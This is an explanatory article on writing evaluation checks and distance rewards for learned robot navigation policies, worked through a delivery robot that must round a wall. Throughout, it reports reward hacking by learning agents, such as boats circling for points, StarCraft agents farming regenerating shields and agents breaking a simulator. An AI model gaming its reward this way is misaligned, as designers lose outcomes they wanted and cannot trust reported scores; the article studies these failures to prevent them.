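# Designing success and safety checks for learned navigation and control policies

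## What the checks judge, and why they are written before training

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers write some policies by hand. For a learned policy, a training program adjusts the many numbers inside a model, usually a neural network, until the model's actions score well on practice runs. Reading those numbers reveals little about what the robot will do, and Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can meet too many situations for anyone to try them all. People therefore judge a policy by its behaviour in a sample of runs. A check is a rule that takes the record of one run and gives a pass, a fail or a measured value, such as the smallest gap between the robot and a wall.

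### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At every step, the policy picks an action, the room (or a simulation of it) changes, and a reward function returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward.

The other common route is imitation. A person drives the robot while it records what it senses and what the person does, and training then fits a model to reproduce the person's action in each recorded situation. The simplest version is called behaviour cloning. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, used it to teach robot arms to push a bowl, flip a pancake and fold a shirt. Behaviour cloning needs no reward, but it still trains on a stand-in for the outcome people want, so a policy can copy a person closely on average and still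 drop the pancake. Checks depend only on what the robot did, so they apply to both kinds of policy in the same way.

An episode is one run of the policy from a start state until an ending rule applies, for example arrival, a crash or a limit on the number of steps. The trajectory is the record of that episode. Betten and colleagues write it as

τ = ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, r₁, a₂, s₂, r₂, …⟩

where s stands for a state, a for an action and r for a reward. A check can ignore the rewards in this record, and most checks should.

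The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many algorithms discount it, which means that they give later rewards less weight. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses the standard form, in which the learner seeks the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γᵗ rₜ, summed from t = 1 to the last step T

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full. At γ = 0.99 a reward 160 steps away counts for about a fifth of its face value, since 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20. So even the return is a choice that somebody made for the sake of learning, and two designers who want exactly the same behaviour may compute it differently.

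### The reward and the evaluation are different functions

Training changes the policy to increase the reward, and the designer uses the evaluation to judge whether the resulting policy is any good. People confuse the reward with the evaluation because both usually go up when the robot improves, and because the same simulator often computes both.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of test problems from the AI company DeepMind, uses separate functions for the agent's reward and for what the designers want. The reward function, R, determines the reward the agent receives. The performance function, R*, scores what the designers want, and the agent never observes it. In each problem, a simulated agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. In several problems, R gives +50 for entering a goal cell and −1 for every step,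 so a run that reaches the goal on its 20th step has an undiscounted return of 30, and a run that never reaches it has −100.

The boat race shows how much R and R* can differ. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and R gives 3 points each time the boat enters an arrow-marked cell in the arrow's direction. R* measures net clockwise travel. A boat that shuttles back and forth over a single arrow earns as much reward as one that sails laps, but its R* stays near zero. In another environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. R does not depend on where the box ends up, but R* subtracts 5 if the agent leaves it stuck against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner.

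Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in these worlds. In the boat race, the box world and two others, both algorithms earned high reward but scored badly on R*. The boats moved back and forth on the arrows, and the agents pushed the box where they could not get it back. The learning itself worked, because both algorithms maximised the reward they received.

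Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, meaning that R and R* differ. They contrast it with a robustness problem, in which R and R* agree but the agent fails to score well. An agent that overcomes a robustness problem gets more reward, so training pushes in the right direction. A faulty reward gives the learner no incentive to correct the fault, and further training may only make the policy better at exploiting it. The training curve cannot show this, because the return is computed from the faulty reward.

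R* has its own weakness as a model for checks on a physical robot. It combines success and safety into one score, so an agent that stands still and harms nothing can rank below one that reaches the goal unsafely. Leike and colleagues accept this because they treat R* as the true reward. Separate checks are better for deciding whether a machine may drive among people, because they show a crash regardless of how quickly the robot arrived.

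Designers can sometimes train a policy directly on the evaluation, which removes the gap between the two, but more often the evaluation gives too little guidance. A robot that begins by driving at random will almost never round a wall and stop at a goal by luck, so a reward that only repeats the arrival check teaches it almost nothing for a long time. Designers then add reward for something that happens sooner and is easy to measure, such as getting closer to the goal. That quantity is a proxy, and when the goal is behind a wall, it can reward the robot for driving into the wall.

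Cost is another obstacle. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing video game, treats reward design as a search for the reward R whose trained policy scores highest on a separate fitness function F, and it assumes that F is unavailable during the search. If F is the judgment of human experts, for instance, consulting them throughout training is too expensive. The paper also raises a fair objection to writing checks: F can be as hard to design as R, because "success" may be too vague or too complex to quantify. This is true of some tasks, but a check has an easier job than a reward. It only has to recognise a good run afterwards from the full record, whereas the reward has to steer a learner that has never seen one.

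Several recent projects keep their success criteria strictly separate from training. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), in which language models set up robot training tasks, uses its criteria only for evaluation, so they do not affect the reward, the termination rules or the training. A policy for its simulated humanoid passes if, in at least 16 of 20 episodes, the robot completes the full 16 s without early termination, keeps its base at or above 0.60 m, and averages at least 0.50 m/s forwards. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards that a model generates from video, hides its success signals from both the policy and the reward model.

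The reward can resemble the checks even though the two are separate. For example, it may include a bonus for arrival and a penalty for a crash. But the designer should not rewrite the checks to match whatever behavior the reward produces.

### Why the checks come first

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a run in which a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, paused for a few seconds with the cup above the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Three of them watched the run. Two called it a failure and one called it a success, because they had not agreed beforehand whether the cup had to stay upright. They recommend writing such criteria ahead of time, and having the person who designs the behaviour write them and somebody else apply them, since a second reader notices gaps that the writer misses.

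Numerical criteria can drift in the same way. *SOLE-R1* counts a run as successful if the success condition holds at any moment of the episode. For an arm that must reach a series of points, *LLMs as MDP Designers* requires the arm's tip to stay within 0.10 m of each target throughout a final second. An arm that swings through every target without stopping would pass the first type of check and fail the second. Both definitions are defensible. Even an honest designer who chooses between them after watching the arm swing, with a deadline near, is likely to choose the one the arm passes, and the score then depends on that choice as much as on the policy.

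Choosing which policy to score can also bias a result. Training produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the policy at different stages, and some will do better than others on a given set of episodes by chance. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of how robots can collect their own training data, therefore fixes the number of training steps in advance in its simulated experiments and scores only the final checkpoint.

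A missing check does more damage than a loose one, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. *CriticHack* (2026) gives the clearest experimental case. In a drawer-opening task, policies trained with rewards from Robometer, a learned model that scores robot behaviour from images, improved their success in all five training runs, but also acted on the wrong object more often in all five. Five runs rewarded by the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. Since the task, the layout and the optimiser were the same, the difference comes from the reward. A team that plotted only reward and success would have seen both rise and missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

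*RVN-Bench* (2026) notes that two well-known tests of robot navigation, Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench, disregard collisions entirely. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated homes, where success means stopping within 3 m of the goal, and counted contacts in the successful episodes. Depending on the agent, between 38.5% and 56.8% of those episodes included at least one contact, and the agent with the highest success rate also had the highest share of successful episodes with contact. "Contact" here means only that the simulator shortened a forward move at the edge of the free floor, so these figures do not measure how many runs would have damaged anything. They do show that the success rate carried almost no information about contacts.

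Robot arms show a similar gap between success and safety. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the eighteen policies in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) average 94.7% on success and 68.3% on safety. On a set of household tasks, one policy ranks first of nine on success but sixth on safety, so choosing by success alone would mean passing over five safer policies.

Designers cannot foresee every failure, and the first trained policies often reveal some that the checks miss. A team that discovers a new failure should add a check for it, keep the old checks unchanged, and apply the new one to every stored trajectory, including those of the policies it prefers. It should then run fresh episodes before reporting a result, because the old episodes prompted the new check and cannot test it independently. Writing the checks before training is still useful because it makes later changes to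 them visible.

### The delivery robot

For example, a small, disc-shaped delivery robot drives on a flat floor and has to carry a parcel to a goal on the other side of a wall.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Robot radius | 0.20 m |
| Top speed | 0.5 m/s |
| Time between actions | 0.1 s |
| Braking | 0.5 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 s |
| Room | 10 m by 8 m |
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 4 m |
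| Shortest-path distance to the goal | 8 m |

The room measures 10 m from west to east and 8 m from south to north, with its south-west corner at (0, 0). The robot starts with its centre at (3, 2), and the goal is due east at (7, 2). Between them, a thin wall runs north along x = 5 from the south side of the room to y = 5.22, leaving a 2.78 m opening at the north end.

The straight line from start to goal is 4 m long and passes through the wall, so the robot has to drive up to the wall's tip, round it and come back down the other side. The robot's radius is 0.20 m, so its centre must stay at least that far from the tip. The shortest possible route has two straight legs of about 3.79 m each and an arc of about 0.43 m around the tip, 8.0 m in all. This length is the shortest-path distance, also called the geodesic distance.

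The fastest run follows from the top speed:

8 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 16 s, and 16 s ÷ 0.1 s per action = 160 steps.

A real run will take longer, because the figure assumes full speed from the first instant, no slowing down at the goal, and a path so tight that the robot's edge grazes the wall. (Counting the robot as having arrived once it is within a small radius of the goal shortens the drive by a few steps at most.) The figure is still useful before training. A robot that could drive through the wall would need 4 m ÷ 0.5 m/s = 8 s, or 80 steps. If a log shows an arrival after about 80 steps, the robot has driven through the wall, and the designer should fix the simulator before interpreting the success rate.

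### The order of work

For this robot, and for most learned policies, the work runs in six steps.

1. Name the outcomes in plain words. The robot must reach the goal, touch nothing, stay in the room, finish in reasonable time and move in a way that people nearby can tolerate.
2. Write each check as a rule on a trajectory, with its threshold and its units.
3. Combine the checks into one verdict, and decide which failures no other merit can offset.
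4. Test the checks and the reward on hand-made trajectories: a clean run, a run into the wall, a robot that circles near the goal. The checks should sort them correctly, and the reward should pay the clean run most. This catches faults that designers otherwise find by training, watching and adjusting the reward.
5. Train the policy, and leave the checks alone while it trains.
6. Run enough episodes, from start states chosen beforehand, to tell a good policy from a lucky one. Passing them all still leaves room for faults that no episode touched: as Leike and colleagues warn, a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

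## How rewards for goal distance go wrong

Designers turn distance to the goal into a reward in four common ways. In the table, dₜ is the distance to the goal after step t. The last three columns give the delivery robot's reward for one step about 2 m from the goal, either at top speed or standing still.

| Form | Reward at step t | Driving towards the goal | Standing still | Driving away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
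| Distance penalty | −dₜ | about −2 | −2 | about −2 |
| Signed progress | dₜ₋₁ − dₜ | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Positive-only progress | max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Closeness bonus | 1 − tanh(dₜ/σ) | about 0.24 | 0.24 | about 0.24 |

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the closeness bonus is 1 at the goal and fades with distance. The length σ, here 2 m, sets how fast it fades.

Each form also needs a definition of distance. Straight-line distance requires only the coordinates of the robot and the goal, while shortest-path distance also requires a map, which a simulator usually has. Only the reward uses that map, so the trained policy can drive without one.

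### What progress adds up to

Over an episode of n steps with no discounting, signed progress cancels term by term:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ

The return is the starting distance to the goal minus the final distance. With distance measured in a straight line, the delivery robot earns 4 on every run that ends exactly on the goal, even if it scrapes the wall, laps the room twice or moves jerkily the whole way.

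This cancellation is useful because the robot can never collect more than d₀, however long it drives. But it also makes the return independent of anything that happens between the first position and the last. A designer who cares about contact, time or smoothness has to cover them with other reward terms during training and with checks afterwards.

### The wall trap

If the delivery robot drives due east from its start, it hits the wall when its centre is 2.2 m from the goal in a straight line. At the tip of the wall, halfway along the correct route, its centre is still 4.0 m from the goal. Any reward based on straight-line distance therefore gives more to a robot stuck against the wall than to one that has completed half the correct route.

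On the correct route, the straight-line distance first shrinks to 3.5 m and then grows back to almost 4 m at the tip. Signed progress over this first half is therefore roughly zero, while driving into the wall gains 1.8 in 36 steps. Training improves a policy mostly by making small changes to its behavior, and near the wall most small changes reduce the reward. To get out, the robot must lose nearly all of its 1.8 before it can gain any new reward.

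Without discounting, reaching the goal returns 4 and stopping at the wall returns 1.8, so stopping at the wall is only a local optimum, a policy better than similar ones but not the best overall. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping at the wall scores higher, at 1.50 against 1.39, because its rewards come early. The drive to the goal makes most of its progress in the second half, when each unit of progress is discounted by more than half. The distance penalty gives the same ranking, with a total penalty of about 246 for standing at the wall forever and about 257 for driving to the goal.

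An arrival bonus easily reverses these rankings. With signed progress, a bonus of 1 is enough. The bonus makes the right behaviour optimal, but the robot still has to reach the goal before it can learn from the bonus.

Rewarding progress in shortest-path distance removes most of the trap. From the wall, the robot still has 7.5 m to drive, so moving east to the wall earns only about 0.5, while the first 1.8 m of the correct route earns the full 1.8. A robot at the wall also earns progress as soon as it turns north. (A simulator that lets robots slide along walls can hide the trap, because a robot that pushes at an angle drifts towards the tip.) However, the shortest path grazes the tip, so a reward for following it is highest when the robot leaves no clearance.

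### Driving back and forth

A robot that backs out of a dead end makes negative progress. Some designers do not want to punish this, so they count only positive progress. Moving forward and back then no longer cancels out in the total reward. The delivery robot can repeatedly drive 1 m towards the goal and 1 m back, earning 1 for each round trip. Each trip takes about 40 steps, ignoring the time needed to reverse. The correct route earns about 4.5 in straight-line progress under this reward, so the robot earns more from five round trips than from reaching the goal, and it can continue making them.

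Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. It gained reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

The same asymmetry can appear without any distance in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine learning systems that surprised their developers. In one, from the combat game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. Some shields regenerate, so the agents learned to wear a shield down, let it recover and wear it down again instead of destroying the unit. The reward added points for each loss of shield and subtracted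 none for the recovery, just as a positive-only progress reward subtracts nothing for the drive back.

The best-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on the game's score that found it could earn points without finishing the race, by turning in a wide circle in a lagoon and knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

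Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the target points as extra reward meant to guide the boat, and say they changed which behaviour was best. Dharna and colleagues put more weight on the course, because the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. Both explanations are right, and the second also matters for the delivery robot. In an empty room, straight-line and shortest-path distance are equal and there is no wall trap, so a designer who tests the reward only there will find nothing wrong with it.

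Signed progress gives exactly zero reward for a round trip, so it doesn't encourage driving back and forth but barely discourages it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Think before Go*, where agents search simulated homes for the place shown in a photograph. Their starting reward was signed progress on shortest-path distance, minus 0.01 per step, with bonuses near the goal. They judge that this reward leaves an agent prone to short oscillations and backtracking, so they added a penalty for every metre driven and another for short-term backtracking.

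When progress is measured along the shortest route, each metre driven on that route adds 1 to the reward, and the first of these penalties subtracts its weight. A weight above 1 therefore makes every metre a net loss until the robot collects the arrival bonus. With straight-line distance, the delivery robot gains only 4 over its 8 m route, an average of 0.5 per metre, so the limit on the weight drops to 0.5.

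### Crashing early and never arriving

If each step is penalized by the distance to the goal and a crash ends the episode, the policy may get the highest total reward by crashing early, because every further step adds to the penalty.

When the delivery robot drives into the wall, its straight-line distance to the goal averages about 3.1 m over 36 steps, for a return of about −112. When it drives to the goal, the distance averages about 2.83 m over 160 steps, for a return of about −452. Crashing therefore returns about 340 more than arriving, unless the arrival bonus and the crash penalty together exceed that difference.

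Shortest-path distance does not help here. The crash then returns about −277 and the arrival about −640, a difference of roughly 360.

Discounting makes a crash penalty more effective than an arrival bonus of the same size. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference they must offset shrinks to about 163. The arrival bonus comes after 160 steps and keeps only a fifth of its value, while the crash penalty comes after 36 steps and keeps about 70%. A crash penalty of about 235 would therefore be enough on its own, but an arrival bonus alone would have to be around 800.

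A time penalty can create the same incentive. Suppose the reward is undiscounted, signed straight-line progress minus a small penalty c at every step. Without an arrival bonus or a crash penalty, the crash returns 1.8 − 36c and the arrival returns 4 − 160c, so the crash earns more once c exceeds about 0.018. A designer who subtracts 0.02 per step to make the robot hurry would therefore reward it more for hitting the wall than for arriving.

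Positive rewards cause the opposite problem. With a closeness bonus of up to 1 per step, every step near the goal earns something, and arrival ends the episode and with it the income. At a discount factor of 0.99, a stream of 1 per step for ever is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

so a robot that hovers just outside the success radius can earn up to 100. The arrival bonus has to exceed this. With no discounting, the value of hovering grows with the length of the episode, and the designer has to compare the bonus with the number of steps allowed.

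In *From Seeing to Experiencing*, He, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation policy for wheeled and legged robots on videos of robots driving, then improved it by reinforcement learning in simulated streets. Arrival earns 2000, a collision −200 and leaving the walkable area −10, and each ends the episode. The closeness bonus uses the tanh formula at two scales, σ = 10 and σ = 2, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the reward adds the two bonuses, a robot hovering near the goal can earn up to 200 in discounted reward. The arrival bonus is ten times that, so a robot near the goal should always finish.

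The bonus must also be large enough to matter when the robot starts far from the goal. If the delivery robot, which takes 0.1 s steps, uses the same reward, a bonus of 2000 has a discounted value of about 400 at the start, 160 steps from the goal. Waiting just short of the wall, 2.2 m from the goal, earns 0.98 per step, for a discounted total of about 98. The bonus therefore outweighs waiting at the wall, and because each step earns reward, the robot has no reason to crash early.

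The smoothness term is much weaker. It subtracts 0.005 for each radian of heading change, so a full spin on the spot lowers the reward by only about 0.03, while a single step near the goal can add almost 2. A policy trained on this reward could wobble a lot with little penalty, and only a separate check on its motion would detect the wobbling.

Even when a policy earns the most reward by reaching the goal, training can fail to teach it to do so. In simulated scenes with obstacles, the full system of He and colleagues succeeded in 57% of runs. A variant apparently without the pretraining on video, labelled PPO after a standard training algorithm, succeeded in 2%. Calculating the reward for different behaviours can rule out a bad design, but it cannot show that a policy will learn the behaviour that earns the most.

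### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Reward shaping is extra reward that guides learning, beyond the reward for the outcome itself. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which kind of shaping is safe to add to any task. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and adds at every step

F = γΦ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)

where sₜ is the state after step t and γ is the learner's own discount factor. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted sum of F collapses to

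γⁿ⁺¹Φ(sₙ) − γΦ(s₀)

If the potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, or if the episode never ends, only the term for the starting state remains. The policy cannot change where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best. By the theorem's converse, any shaping reward that does not have this form changes the best policy in some task.

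For goal distance, the natural potential is Φ = −d, which gives F = dₜ₋₁ − γdₜ. This is signed progress plus a small correction of (1 − γ)dₜ at each step. On the delivery robot, the correction gives a reward of 0.022 per step for standing still at the wall. The proof requires this reward, even though it looks like a mistake. Under plain signed progress, driving to the wall and waiting there forever scored 1.50, while driving to the goal scored 1.39. With the correction, both total 3.96, so the arrival bonus alone determines which is better.

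The condition on ending states is easy to miss in code. If the designer uses the closeness bonus as the potential and forgets to set it to zero after a crash, the robot keeps some of the credit for being close to the goal when it crashed. Step limits need separate treatment, because a robot that runs out of time has not reached an ending state of the task.

The theorem doesn't correct flaws in the underlying reward. If the designer rewards arrival but doesn't penalize contact, the best policy may scrape along the wall with or without shaping. The theorem also covers only the shaping term, so a time penalty or a smoothness term can still change the best policy. Finally, it describes the policies that a perfect search would find, and training always stops short of that. A potential based on straight-line distance still rewards the robot for driving at the wall early on, and a learner that explores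 too little can get stuck there.

### Two repairs from 2026

Liang, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, trained a four-legged robot to walk to a series of goals in mazes and other terrain. Their progress reward compares the robot's straight-line distance with the smallest distance it has reached so far on the way to the current goal, and pays only for the improvement:

reward = λ · max(closest distance so far − dₜ, 0)

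where λ is a weight. A robot that drives 1 m forwards and 1 m back earns nothing on the second trip, so oscillation no longer pays. Retreat costs nothing either. The total cannot exceed λ times the starting distance.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the wall trap remains, because the robot still collects reward for each new closest distance on its way into a dead end. For the delivery robot, with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route to the goal has a discounted return of about 1.45. A detour that first drives up to the wall, stops just short of it and then goes round has a return of about 1.93, because the robot is rewarded early for 1.8 m of progress. After leaving the wall, it earns nothing for more than 5 m, until it comes within 2.2 m of the goal on the far side.

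Liang and colleagues add a time penalty to discourage such trips, along with a penalty for returning to places already visited. For the delivery robot, the time penalty would have to be about 0.1 per step to make the direct route better. That is twice the progress reward for a step at top speed, and a penalty that large brings back the incentive to end the episode early. An arrival bonus of a little over 10 is a safer way to make the direct route better.

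They also point out a problem that no choice of weights removes. A robot that cannot see behind the wall does not know whether the direct route is blocked, so moving closer to the goal may be sensible.

*X-NavDP* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a map to compute the reward. The policy plans a short path, the robot follows it for 3 s, and the reward then measures how much shorter the remaining route to the goal has become, using the route with the lowest total weight. Cells near obstacles have higher weights, about 1.5 at 0.2 m from an obstacle and 1.1 at 1 m, which counters the tendency of shortest paths to graze corners.

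The progress term rewards progress only when the robot has moved forwards, so reversing towards the goal gets no reward. To let the robot back out of traps, the term applies no penalty when the robot clearly retreats while turning more than 60°, or when it makes little progress over an interval while turning more than 20°. In other cases it penalises slow progress.

These exemptions come close to letting a robot collect reward by driving in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did. At the limits of 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second, a robot drives in a circle with a radius of 1 m and turns about 86° in every 3 s interval. It gets no penalty on the half of the circle that leads away from the goal, and it can earn reward on the half that leads towards it.

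A separate penalty of 0.025 per simulator step keeps a robot from gaining reward by circling. For the wheeled robot, the penalty totals 0.75 per interval. The progress term gives at most 1.125 per interval, and a circling robot can collect it at most half the time, so circling loses reward on average. Copying the progress term without the penalty could make circling rewarding again.

That time penalty could also encourage a lost robot to stop moving, because 12 s without movement ends an episode, although collisions do not. For the wheeled robot, the penalty reaches 3 by then, compared with about 30 for a search that lasts until the 122 s limit. A separate penalty for immobility counters this incentive, but its weight has to be high enough to keep a lost robot searching.

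The complete system of Yang and colleagues raised success in 40 unseen simulated scenes from 61.2% to 84.3%. They also changed the training algorithm and the robot's exploration method, and did not test the reward separately, so the gain can't be credited to the reward. They report that the system still fails on detours around long obstacles, especially when the goal is on the other side of a wall. They say the robot loses track of its detour and goes back the way it came because the policy has limited memory, which a better distance reward would not fix.

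### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Every one of these repairs blocks some exploits and leaves others. In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be immune to all of them. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if two policies exist, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a move from one policy to the other improves the proxy and makes the true outcome worse.

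Signed progress and arrival are hackable for the delivery robot, because one policy can score higher than another on progress while arriving less often. Suppose that one policy always drives to the wall and stops, so its undiscounted progress is 1.8 and it never arrives. Another reaches the goal in four runs out of ten and otherwise stays at the start, for an average progress of 1.6.

The main result is that hacking is almost impossible to rule out if the learner may choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant. Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it is safe but cannot repair a faulty reward.

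The argument is simplest for policies that may toss a coin at the start of an episode. Such a policy can use a weighted coin to choose between the policy that both rewards rank highest and the one that both rank lowest. Adjusting the weight gives every return in between, so under each reward, some mixture has the same return as any given third policy. If the two rewards require different weights for this, a mixture with a weight between those two is better than the third policy under one reward and worse under the other. The rewards avoid every such conflict only if they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies whose behaviour depends only on the current state.

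Leaving things out of a reward can be harmless when the choice of policies is smaller. In one of their examples, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and values them equally. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms ignores the third but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic wrongly ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. They prove that every finite set of policies has some proxy that cannot be hacked, even though it is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

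Under this deliberately strict definition, a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would come near either policy. The theorem therefore does not show that a distance reward will fail in practice. It does suggest that designers should compare rewards on a list of behaviours they can name, such as arriving, crashing, circling and hovering, instead of looking for a distance reward that is safe against every policy. Bradley Knox and colleagues have based tests for driving rewards on such comparisons.

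How far a learner exploits a faulty reward depends partly on how capable it is. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to satisfy a slightly wrong reward where a weaker one settles for something closer to what the designer meant. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this idea in 2022 by writing faulty proxy rewards for several simulated tasks and varying aspects of the learner, such as its size and training time. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of the study's nine settings. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, both rewards rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed as the proxy reward kept rising.

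Later work mostly adds cases rather than measurements. Dharna and colleagues report that after researchers closed the shield loophole in StarCraft II, the agents broke the simulator itself. Dharna and colleagues also argue that large models pretrained on internet data can make such failures worse. Their evidence consists of selected anecdotes, so it shows that repairs can fail in this way but not how often.

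A successful early run of the delivery robot is therefore weak evidence that the reward is well designed. A robot with a small network trained for an hour may drive round the wall only because it has not yet found a behaviour that earns more reward. When the team switches to a larger network, a longer training run or a faster robot, it should work through the comparisons again, since any of these changes can let the robot find a new exploit.

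## Write the arrival check

The arrival check takes the trajectory of one episode and decides whether the robot reached the goal. *Navigation with RF Cues* (2026), on robots that navigate with the help of radio signals, gives a compact version:

success = 1 if the last action is STOP and d(p, g) < ε, otherwise 0

where p is the robot's position at the last step, g is the goal, d is the shortest-path distance and ε is the success radius, the distance from the goal within which the robot counts as having arrived. Every part of this line is a choice, and two teams that choose differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

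### Which point to measure

A robot takes up space, so an arrival check must define which point counts as its position. For robots that search for objects, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommends representing the robot by a single point, such as its centre of mass, and measuring from there to the object's surface. Measuring to the object's centre can make success impossible. For example, a robot of radius 0.20 m can't bring its centre closer than 0.70 m to the centre of a pillar 1 m across.

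The delivery robot's goal is a spot on the floor, and the point to measure from is the centre of the disc. Measuring from the nearest edge would extend the radius by 0.20 m.

The arrival check should use measurements from the simulator or an external tracking system, because a check that relied on the robot's own estimates would repeat its mistakes. The policy may still use those estimates to decide when to stop. *HarnessVLN* (2026), a system that navigates with pretrained models, checks its own sensors before it stops. In one search for a picture, its depth reading put the target 1.20 m away and the robot stopped, but the benchmark measured 2.15 m and counted a failure. In another run, the robot estimated that it was just under 1 m from the goal when it was 6.48 m away.

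### Straight-line or shortest-path distance

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends shortest-path distance, because a robot can be close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. With a straight-line radius of 3 m, the delivery robot would count as having arrived after driving 1 m east from the start.

A smaller radius helps only if the goal is far enough from the wall. If the goal were 0.5 m behind the wall, a robot touching the other side would be 0.7 m from the goal and would pass a check with a 1 m radius.

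Batra and colleagues use straight-line distance to the object, but they also recommend requiring that the robot can see it. This keeps the check from counting a robot behind an opaque wall as having arrived, but not one behind a glass wall. The 2020 Habitat Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, used both straight-line and shortest-path distance. Its organisers listed viewpoints within 1 m of each object from which a robot could see it. A robot had to stop within 0.1 m of one of these viewpoints by shortest-path distance.

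Some arrival checks still use straight-line distance. *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses different arrival rules for different tests. Two tests require the robot to stop less than 1.0 m from an approved viewpoint, measured along the shortest path. In another, the robot completes a target by coming within 2.0 m of the object, measured horizontally, with no other condition, so a robot in the next room could pass.

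Measuring shortest-path distance requires both a map that accounts for the robot's width and a rule for unreachable goals. Guo and colleagues found three episodes with unreachable targets and counted them as successes with perfect path scores. In a test of 120 episodes, three automatic successes add 2.5 percentage points to the success rate. It is better to remove such episodes before testing.

### How large to make the radius

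Anderson and colleagues suggest twice the robot's body width as a default, which is 0.80 m for the delivery robot. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) uses 0.2 m, the radius of its robot's body. Yang and colleagues use 0.5 m. Batra and colleagues propose starting at 1 m for object search and tightening the limit as robots improve. Tests in which robots follow written directions often use 3 m.

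The table applies these radii to two runs of the delivery robot. In one, the robot rounds the wall and stops 0.6 m short of the goal. In the other, it drives into the wall and stops there, 2.2 m from the goal in a straight line and 7.5 m by the shortest path.

| Radius | Source | Stops 0.6 m short | Stops at the wall, straight-line distance | Stops at the wall, shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
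| 0.2 m | Yokoyama and colleagues | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.5 m | Yang and colleagues | fail | fail | fail |
| 0.8 m | Anderson and colleagues, scaled to this robot | pass | fail | fail |
| 1 m | Batra and colleagues | pass | fail | fail |
| 3 m | tests with written directions | pass | pass | fail |

The right radius depends on what has to happen after arrival. Batra and colleagues treat finding an object as the first step towards handling it, so they tie the radius to the robot's size and reach. The delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a marked spot, and a radius of 0.20 m means the spot is underneath the robot when it stops. A radius of 3 m would let it stop 5 m into its 8 m route.

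Human judgement can help set the thresholds. In *Planning with the Views* (2026), agents look for the viewpoint from which a target image was taken. Annotators compared the view from each agent's final position with the target image and judged whether both showed the same place. Thresholds of 0.5 m and 30° matched their judgements best, with 92% accuracy. When the distance threshold was raised to 1 m, the annotators accepted only 72% of the runs that passed.

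Any radius produces near misses. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) includes a run that stopped 3.03 m from the goal and counted as a failure because the radius was 3 m. Batra and colleagues point out that a robot that drives 30 m and stops just outside the radius gets the same score as one that never moves.

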